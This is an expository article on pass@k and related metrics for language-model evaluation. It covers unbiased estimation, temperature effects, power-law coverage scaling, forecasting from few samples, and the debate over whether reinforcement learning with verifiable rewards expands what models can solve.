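# Pass@k, sampling budgets and interaction depth as measures of a model's capability ceiling

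## What pass@k measures and how it is estimated

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts by an AI model solves a task. OpenAI researchers popularized it in 2021 as a score for programs written by language models. Evaluators have since used it with k in the hundreds or thousands to estimate the most a model can do. The meaning of such an estimate depends on how they sample and check the attempts.

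### Attempts, verifiers and budgets

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. Evaluators control the randomness with a number called the temperature. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, write the rule as

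probability of the next token = softmax(logits / τ)

where τ is the temperature. Take two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 1. At τ = 1 the draw picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, at τ = 0.2 it does so 99.3% of the time, and at τ = 2 only 62%. At τ = 0 the top token always wins, so in principle every run produces the same text.

At any temperature above zero, two runs on the same task can end differently. Each independent run is one attempt. For a simple coding question, an attempt is a single block of code. An agent is a model connected by software to tools such as a search engine or a command line. It works in a loop, in which it takes an action, receives the environment's response, and acts again. One action with its response is a turn, and the full record of an attempt is its trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, calls an attempt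 a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript". It distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A verifier determines whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a set of unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its results with known ones), a reference answer, or another model acting as judge. The evaluator also limits the number of attempts per task (k), the number of turns per attempt (T), and often the total budget across all attempts (B), usually measured in tokens. For agents, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) combines the first two limits into pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with at most T turns per attempt. At T = 0, the agent has to answer from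 memory.

For one task, let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its tasks. The order of those steps matters. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine a population in which three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.2 and one quarter have p = 0.8, so that pass@1 is 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.88. Computing pass@5 for each type of task and then averaging gives 0.75, which is the right figure, because extra attempts add almost nothing on tasks that the model already solves four times in five.

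The value of p also doesn't depend on the model alone. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) defines p only after fixing the prompt, the sampling settings, the resource limit, the rule for extracting an answer and the scorer. Changing any of these changes what is measured. For agents, p also depends on the surrounding software, which determines which tools the model can call and what it sees of the results.

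### Three meanings of "capability ceiling"

A model's capability ceiling may mean the tasks it can solve at all, those it can solve within a stated budget, or those it can solve every time.

A nonzero chance of success per attempt, p > 0, is almost uninformative about a model's ability. If p is above zero, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so pass@k tends to 1. And p is nearly always above zero, because softmax at any positive temperature gives every token some probability, so any answer short enough to fit in the output has some chance of appearing. This is true even of a model with random weights. If such a model drew each token evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would write a given 100-token solution about once in 10^470 attempts, and its pass@k would still tend to 1. Some sampling settings discard improbable tokens and can make p exactly zero, but that result depends on the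 setting as much as on the model.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that zero observed successes do not show that the true probability of success is zero. If a model has a 0.015 probability of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail all of 200 attempts about one time in twenty, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. The task itself may also be broken, with an ambiguous specification or a faulty verifier. Anthropic advises engineers that this is the usual cause when a leading model fails all of 100 attempts.

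An evaluator can measure a model's capability ceiling under a stated budget. Coverage, another name for pass@k, is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and the set of those tasks is its capability boundary for that budget. A task with a success probability of p = 0.005 per attempt is usually outside the boundary at k = 10, but has a 39% chance of falling inside it at k = 100 and a 99% chance at k = 1,000. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) defines the hardness of a question as the number of attempts that brings the chance of at least one success to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For p = 0.005, that is roughly 200 attempts. On this view, whether a model can do a task depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

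Pass@k also depends on the budget within each attempt. If an agent reaches its turn or token limit while still working, the verifier records a failure. This failure is budget-censored, because the agent might have succeeded with a higher limit. Raising k adds more attempts without extending the limit on each one.

Reliability can be measured with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which equals p^k. The τ-bench benchmark for customer-service agents introduced this metric. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 42% chance of succeeding every time and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. With more attempts, the first number falls towards 0 and the second rises towards 100%. Pass@k is useful to someone who needs a single working program and can test each candidate, while pass@1 and pass^k are more relevant to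 someone whose customers each get one attempt.

All three ceilings describe the model as currently trained. Milletarì and Kundu note that pass@k does not predict or bound what the same model could do after further training.

### From pseudocode search to Codex

Pass@k grew out of work on program synthesis. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) aimed to translate line-by-line pseudocode into working C++ programs. A translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, trying the most probable combination first. Each trial allowed one call to the compiler and one run on a set of public test cases. *SPoC* reported the "success rate at B", the share of tasks for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. The best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials, against about 25% for the single most probable translation.

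These trials were not independent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not describe the search's results. The search never tried the same program twice, and its better versions used compiler errors to avoid faulty lines. The system also had to submit one final program, which was then run on hidden tests. Later work kept the idea of a success rate under a budget of tries, with success determined by running the code.

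Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave pass@k its present form. They had fine-tuned GPT language models on public Python code from GitHub and called the result Codex. The usual scores for generated code measured textual overlap with a reference solution, a poor guide because two programs can look alike and behave differently. They therefore wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name, its arguments and a short description of what it should do, and comes with unit tests, 7.7 on average. They wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones.

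For each problem they drew n = 200 attempts and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems at one attempt. Within 100 attempts it solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract, and 72.3% according to its table of results. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none at one attempt. A selection of the results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
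|---|---|---|---|
| TabNine (a commercial autocomplete system) | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Codex, 12 million parameters | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 679 million parameters | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The averages combine problems with very different success rates. On three sample problems in the paper, the largest model's single-attempt success rates are 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Ten attempts make almost no difference on the easiest problem, but raise the success rate to 84% on the middle one and only 5% on the hardest.

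Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts is correct, so it assumes a perfect selector, one that recognises a correct attempt whenever there is one. Without such a selector, a user who asks 100 times may end up with a correct program less than 70% of the time even if pass@100 is 70%. On HumanEval, the unit tests served as the selector. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of removing them using Codex-S, a version of Codex that they trained further on correctly implemented standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% within 100 attempts when the tests chose among them. When the researchers instead chose the attempt with the highest average token log-probability, it solved 44.5%. Without the tests, the gain from repeated attempts therefore fell from about 40 points to about 7.

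The same paper shows how much a score can depend on the time limit for running programs. Codex solved 3.2% of the competition-level problems in another benchmark, APPS, within 1,000 attempts per problem. Many of its programs failed no test but ran past the three-second limit, and counting those as solutions raises the figure to 5.9%.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Nobody observes p. The direct way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts on each task and report the share of tasks with a success. This is correct on average but noisy, because all k attempts on a task go into a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute for each task

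1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures, so the whole expression is the share with at least one success. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the evaluation it averages out to the true pass@k. Any group of k attempts out of the n is a set of k independent attempts, so scoring the group 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. The estimator is the mean of these scores over all groups of k, and a mean of unbiased estimates is unbiased. The overlap between groups affects the estimator's variance but not its average.

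The original proof works through the distribution of the number of successes, which is binomial. It rests on the identity C(n−i, k) × C(n, i) = C(n, k) × C(n−k, i). With its help the expected value of the failure term becomes

Σ C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i) = (1−p)^k × Σ C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−k−i)

with i running from 0 to n − k. The last sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, so it equals 1, and (1−p)^k remains.

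The simpler plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, substitutes c/n for p in the formula for pass@k and is too low on average. Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts succeed and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five attempts, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672.

The difference arises because the plug-in formula describes drawing five times from the ten recorded attempts with replacement. Five such draws hit the same attempt more than once about 70% of the time, and redrawing a failure adds no new chance of success. Mathematically, (1 − x)^k is convex, so random error in c/n raises the average of (1 − c/n)^k and lowers the average of the plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k.

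An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the results the evaluation might have produced equals the true value, so it can still be off for any one result. In the example, if p really is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, which matches the plug-in estimate and not the unbiased one. But with p = 0.2, ten attempts yield no success about 11% of the time, and both estimates are then 0. The unbiased estimator offsets those cases with higher values in the others and averages 0.672, while the plug-in averages 0.594. More attempts shrink the plug-in's error only slowly, and Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k. A laboratory that used the plug-in could therefore raise its model's score simply by making more attempts.

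The larger n is relative to k, the less noisy the estimate. When exactly one attempt in n succeeds, the estimate is k/n. In the Codex experiment, with n = 200 and k = 100, one success on a problem gave an estimate of 0.5, and two gave 0.75. When k = n, the estimate for each task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* treats this indicator as showing whether the model is capable of solving the task at that depth of interaction. That interpretation relies too heavily on a small sample. With n = k = 100, the task with p = 0.005 comes out as "capable" in 39% of evaluations and "not capable" in the rest, with no change in the model.

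Walder and Karkhanis prove that pass@k has no unbiased estimate when k is greater than n. The average of anything computed from n attempts is a polynomial of degree at most n in p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. Singh and Singh show that adding tasks does not make up for the missing attempts if the evaluator treats the tasks as random draws from a population and looks only at the counts of successes. Two populations of tasks can then produce identical counts at n attempts per task and still differ in pass@k for every k above n. Using a public set of 10,000 attempts per task, they tested how well 16 attempts per task would have pinned down the failure rate at k = 1,000. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate compatible with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A published pass@1,000 based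 on a few dozen attempts is therefore a forecast whose accuracy depends on a statistical model of how difficulty varies across tasks.

The uncertainty in a pass@k estimate comes from both the limited number of attempts and the limited number of tasks. More attempts give a more precise estimate of p for each task in the benchmark, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty about tasks in general. Milletarì and Kundu simulate a benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error of its pass@1 is 0.073, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 0.025. Their formula gives a standard error of zero for a task when every observed attempt fails, but that doesn't make the estimate certain.

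Even comparisons of average scores are noisy when models attempt each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 trajectories from three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Estimates of pass@1 from one attempt per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, so setting the temperature to 0 does not make an agent repeatable in practice. Many published improvements are no larger than this variation.

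### Why the best temperature rises with k

Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature depended on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed this to the greater diversity of attempts at higher temperatures, which helps because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct.

The attempts are independent at every temperature, so temperature can affect pass@k only by changing p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. At a low temperature a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so p is close to 1 on tasks where that answer is right. Where it is wrong, p is close to 0 and repeated attempts help little. A higher temperature makes the model fail more often on some tasks it had been getting right, but occasionally produces a right answer on the others. Suppose the success probabilities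 on two tasks are 0.95 and 0.001 at a low temperature, and 0.60 and 0.03 at a higher one. Average pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.32, while average pass@100 rises from 0.55 to 0.98. With 100 attempts, the first task is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, and the chance of solving the second rises from about 0.10 to 0.95.

Orly and colleagues measured how the probability of success on each question varies with temperature, typically drawing 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They tested four models on code, mathematics and questions about what one character believes another believes. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. On some, the probability of success was 1 at zero temperature and fell as temperature rose. On the rest, it started at 0, rose to a single peak at some positive temperature, and then fell. At k = 1, the questions that the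 model answers correctly at zero temperature dominate the average and lower the best temperature. As k grows, those questions are almost certain to be solved at least once at any reasonable temperature, so the remaining gains come from questions whose probability of success peaks at a higher temperature.

The best temperature depends on the model as well as on k, which complicates comparisons. Codex-S did best at temperature 0 for pass@1 and at temperature 1 for pass@100. For every k above 1, it did best at slightly higher temperatures than Codex, possibly because its further training had narrowed the range of its answers. Testing both models at the same temperature would have disadvantaged one of them. With separate tuning, Codex-S led by an average of 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100 across model sizes. The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. In the table above, TabNine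 is ahead of the smallest Codex at one and ten attempts but behind it at 100. A fair comparison at a given k requires tuning each model's temperature for that k, and a pass@k curve drawn at one fixed temperature understates the model's performance at either low or high k.

A plateau in pass@k, where more attempts add little measured success, can depend on the sampling temperature. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used a judge model to exclude correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. At a single temperature, increasing the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no additional problems. Spreading the attempts over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised the share of problems solved by 6.7 percentage points, so the plateau reflected the model's limit at that one temperature setting.

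The size of the effect is less certain, since 6.7 points on 30 problems is a difference of two problems. Wu and colleagues also report an average gain of 7.3 points over four models and five benchmarks. For that figure, though, they compare 1,024 attempts at one temperature with about twelve times as many spread over several, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Orly and colleagues, who used some of the same models and benchmarks, computed the best possible division of k attempts among temperatures. It beat any fixed single temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature separately for each k.

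## How success grows with the number of attempts

On most benchmarks, pass@k rises quickly over the first few attempts and then more and more slowly. The best-known measurements come from a 2024 experiment that made up to 10,000 attempts per task. Its curves prompted a theory that explains their shape and several methods for predicting them from fewer attempts.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

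Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 128 | The final answer matches the reference |
| MATH, harder mathematics problems | 128 | The final answer matches the reference |
| MiniF2F-MATH, theorems in the formal language Lean | 130 | The proof checker accepts the proof |
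| CodeContests, competitive programming | 140 | The program passes every test |
| SWE-bench Lite, real software bugs | 300 | The repository's unit tests pass |

On the first four benchmarks, two of Meta's open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, made 10,000 independent attempts at each task. Each attempt at a SWE-bench Lite task was a whole agent trajectory, so the researchers used a different model there, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and stopped at 250 attempts. They also ran smaller models from the Gemma and Pythia families on MATH and CodeContests.

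The models date from 2023 and 2024 and current ones do far better, so the scores are out of date, but the gains from repetition were large. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% within 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B's score rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts, and Pythia-160M's from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Repetition could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 24.0% and 26.7% for $39 and $51.

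Brown and colleagues found that a two-parameter curve, an "exponentiated power law", described most of the results:

coverage ≈ exp(−A × k^(−s))

A and s are positive numbers fitted separately for each model and benchmark. A sets the coverage at one attempt, and s sets how fast the curve approaches 100%. Within a model family, the curves for different models had much the same shape on a logarithmic axis and differed mainly in horizontal position. Raising coverage from one level to another therefore meant multiplying the number of attempts by roughly the same factor for a small model as for a large one.

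The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH visibly deviated from the fitted curve. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, so there was no curve to fit. Brown and colleagues guess that Pythia's training data contained too little code. For any positive s, the formula also tends to 100% as k grows, so it cannot account for tasks that a model will never solve.

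### Why the average falls as a power law

A single task's failure rate after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, decays exponentially and is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1% of the MATH problems unsolved after 100 attempts. If every problem had had the same p, the expected share unsolved after 10,000 attempts would have been 0.171^100, or about 10^−77. The actual share was 1.56%, a reduction by a factor of 11.

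Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of p across tasks. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. The average miss rate is then 65% at 10 attempts, 33% at 100, 16% at 1,000 and 8% at 10,000. Each task's miss rate falls exponentially, yet the average only about halves with every tenfold increase in k. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it. The average miss rate therefore roughly follows the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which shrinks slowly if many tasks have very small p.

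The Beta distribution gives an exact version. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The smaller a is, the more tasks crowd near p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives

expected miss rate = ∫ (1 − p)^k × p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) dp / B(a, b)

where p runs from 0 to 1 and B(a, b), the beta function, is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The factor (1 − p)^k merely adds k to the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another beta function:

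expected miss rate = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large k the second bracket approaches k^(−a), which leaves

expected miss rate ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × k^(−a)

This is a power law with exponent a, and b affects only the constant in front. Halving the misses takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts. That is twice as many if a = 1, about ten times if a = 0.3, and about a thousand times if a = 0.1.

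Nothing here depends on the Beta distribution except its behaviour near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short general argument. Substitute z = pk, so that (1 − p)^k becomes (1 − z/k)^k, which tends to e^(−z). Any density that looks like c × p^(a−1) for small p then gives a miss rate of about c × Γ(a) × k^(−a). Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse as well: under mild conditions, a power law at large k requires a density of that form near zero. (Their theorems concern −log(pass@k), the quantity in Brown and colleagues' formula, but this nearly equals the miss rate once coverage is close to 100%.)

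The theory also explains cases without a power law. If p is above some positive minimum for every task, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially even on the hardest tasks, and so does the average. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly tries to make a model produce harmful content that it has been trained to refuse. The attacker's average success rate followed a power law for most of the models tested. Against Llama 3 8B, the rate rose faster than any power law because every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of near-impossible prompts.

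It is less clear why benchmarks have such tails. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about results that follow a neat law. Under either explanation, the exponent describes one model on one set of tasks, and a different selection of tasks could change it.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already fitted a Beta model to Brown and colleagues' curves. In the notation above, the typical value of a was about 0.35, so halving the misses took about seven times as many attempts. Levi also obtained good fits by assuming instead that all tasks are equally hard but successive attempts are correlated, so that k attempts count as only 1 + 2^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones for some positive κ. Brown and colleagues ran their attempts independently, so correlation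 can't be the literal explanation, and Levi presents this second model as an effective description. Since both models fit well despite their different assumptions, a good fit to the average curve is poor evidence for the mechanism behind it.

Training can change the exponent too. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) presents a simplified linear model in which the exponent grows with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by the tasks. Extra compute helps more in training until the exponent reaches that limit, and more in further attempts afterwards. Levi supports this with simulations and two small tests on real data, none of which used a large language model. Brown and colleagues observed that curves within a model family differ mainly by a sideways shift, which implies a constant exponent. This would fit Levi's account only if those models had already reached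 the limit.

### A plateau or a slow tail

If a share z of the tasks has p = 0, or a p too small for any feasible number of attempts to matter, the miss rate becomes z plus (1 − z) times the earlier expression, and coverage levels off at 1 − z. Levi's 2024 model allows for this by multiplying pass@k by a maximum value.

Such a plateau is hard to recognise from the curve. The table compares two hypothetical populations of tasks. In the first, every task is solvable and p follows a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution. In the second, 5% of the tasks are impossible and p follows Beta(0.4, 1.3) for the rest.

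| Attempts | Coverage, no impossible tasks | Coverage, 5% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.6% | 94.6% |

Up to 10,000 attempts, the curves stay within 2.3 percentage points of each other. With 128 tasks, as in Brown and colleagues' MATH sample, a coverage of about 90% has a standard error of 2.7 points from the choice of tasks alone. An evaluator who stopped at 10,000 attempts couldn't tell from the two curves which population had a ceiling.

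Inspecting unsolved tasks individually can reveal errors in the benchmark. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and Brown and colleagues found that the reference answer to the remaining problem was wrong. In that problem, a man wins $11 on one horse race and loses 1.5 times as much on the next, but the reference solution multiplies 1.5 by 10 instead of 11. The 8-billion-parameter model sometimes gave the wrong reference answer, so it was credited with solving the problem.

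Other benchmark faults add to the tail of tasks with low p without making tasks impossible. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with known correct Python solutions, some of those solutions failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. There, p partly measures the chance of guessing which output the tests accept. In SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 issues had tests that could pass and fail the same code on different runs. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result. Excluding those issues did not change the trend.

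### What zero successes prove

If a model fails all of n attempts at a task, the largest p compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For n = 64 the bound is 4.6%. A task with p = 4.6% would almost surely yield a success within 1,000 attempts, since the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is less than one in 10^20.

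The bound limits what is possible, but the probability of a later success depends on the other tasks. In the first population in the table, the model would solve 56% of the tasks it fails 64 times if it were given a thousand attempts. In the second, where some tasks are impossible, it would solve 52%.

Failures across a whole benchmark limit the average success rate more tightly than the rate on any one task. Each Pythia model failed 10,000 times on each of 140 CodeContests problems. For any single problem, p could still be as high as 0.03%, but the 1.4 million failures together put the average p over all the problems below about two in a million.

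With very few attempts the bound is very loose, and after six failures p could still be as high as 39%. Yet researchers often label a problem "hard" when a handful of attempts all fail. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, tested that practice with four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Depending on the model and benchmark, all six ordinary sampling attempts failed on between 5% and 44% of the questions. The researchers then ran each model six more times, always taking the most probable token. One of these runs was unmodified, and in the other five they replaced one of the model's internal vectors, at the last token of the question, with a substitute such as zeros or random numbers. Together the six runs solved 10–29% of the questions that the model had failed under ordinary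 sampling, while the unmodified run alone solved at most 9%.

Zhou and colleagues call this a blind spot of sampling, though they caution that an edited model is not the original and don't claim the original would reach these answers in ordinary use. The blind spot looks smaller when compared with the effect of extra ordinary attempts. For Mistral-Nemo-12B on MMLU-Pro, they report 322 questions unsolved after six ordinary attempts and 277 after nine. The three extra attempts solved about 14% of those 322 questions, against 17% for three of the runs without randomness. Over all models, benchmarks and budgets from two to nine attempts, replacing one ordinary attempt with an edited run reduced the number of unsolved questions by an average of only 1.66 per 1,000. The experiment is good evidence that zero successes in six attempts is a poor test of difficulty, but weak evidence that sampling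 cannot solve those questions.

### Predicting large k from few attempts

Running 10,000 attempts per task takes a lot of compute, so evaluators want to predict pass@k from far fewer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to do this on recorded data from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used to test jailbreaks. The data contained 10,000 attempts per task, and each method used a small part of them to predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000.

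The most common method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k for values of k within the sample, fits a straight line and extends it to larger k. Its predictions were poor, and often above 100%. Brown and colleagues' exponentiated curve can't exceed 100%, but Kazdan and colleagues identify other problems that affect any curve fitted by ordinary regression. This kind of regression assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, whereas estimates of pass@k at different k all come from the same attempts, so they are neither independent nor equally precise.

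A small sample can also give the wrong slope. Suppose the true miss rate after k attempts is 0.9 × k^(−0.6) + 0.1 × k^(−0.1). The first, steeper term contributes about three quarters of the misses at ten attempts, but the second contributes more than 90% at 10,000. A curve fitted to the first ten attempts would therefore overestimate how fast the miss rate falls at larger k.

The alternative is to estimate how p varies across tasks and compute pass@k from that. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the observed success rates into bins and fitted a distribution to the bins. On artificial data with a known exponent, their error was about a tenth of the regression's. But on the recorded data, Kazdan and colleagues found that this method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, which they attribute to the binning. They instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and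 attempts on each task, which distinguishes no successes in five attempts from none in fifty. They also divided the attempts unevenly among tasks, always giving the next one to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties by the fewest attempts.

The new method's predictions were the closest to the recorded results across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the other methods. In an artificial test with 64 tasks, 256 attempts in total and k = 1,000, its typical error was about 0.4 percentage points when every task received the same number of attempts and 0.2 points with the uneven allocation. The binned method's errors were about 17 and 5 points, respectively. But this test was easy for the new method, because the values of p followed a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is itself a Beta distribution,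 and the true pass@k was about 99.9%.

Forecasting is harder when a benchmark mixes easy tasks with impossible ones. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, so pass@k could not exceed 50%. When every task received the same small number of attempts, the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, and its forecast was too high. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks corrected the error much faster.

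Even with unlimited attempts, the method converges on the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may not match the real distribution. The data used to test it include only 10,000 attempts, too few to detect success rates much below one in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher.

Singh and Singh proved that success counts from n attempts per task do not determine pass@k for any k larger than n. They recommend reading a forecast alongside the full range of values that the same counts allow. A forecast that matches well at moderate k can still be wrong at larger k. The two populations in the table have almost the same pass@k at 1,000 attempts, but at a million attempts one leaves 1.4% of its tasks unsolved and the other 5.4%.

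## Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and laboratories have used it heavily to improve models at mathematics and coding. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used pass@k to test whether RLVR enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Given enough attempts, models usually solved more problems before the training than after it. The researchers concluded that current RLVR adds no new reasoning abilities, but others have since disputed this.

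### How RLVR changes a model

At each training step, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, often eight, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the weight of each attempt in this adjustment is

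weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the probability of success per attempt is p = 0.001, a group of eight contains at least one success only 0.8% of the time.

This makes it hard for RLVR to teach a model to solve problems it never solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that algorithms of this family make no progress if the model cannot produce a correct answer, though the review describes the wider debate as unresolved. But most models solve some training problems and fail on others, and training on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on the rest.

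### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they started from base models, which are trained only to predict text. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For coding and visual problems, they mostly started from models already trained to follow instructions, as is common practice. Most of the RLVR-trained models came from public projects.

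The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems with images. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6 with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks, and up to 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

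At k = 1, the RLVR-trained models outperformed their base models, but the base models overtook them in all three domains as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two other trained models known for strong results on AIME 2024 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that benchmark but eventually fell behind too.

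The distribution of success rates shows how the pass@k curves can cross. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.0005 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.56.

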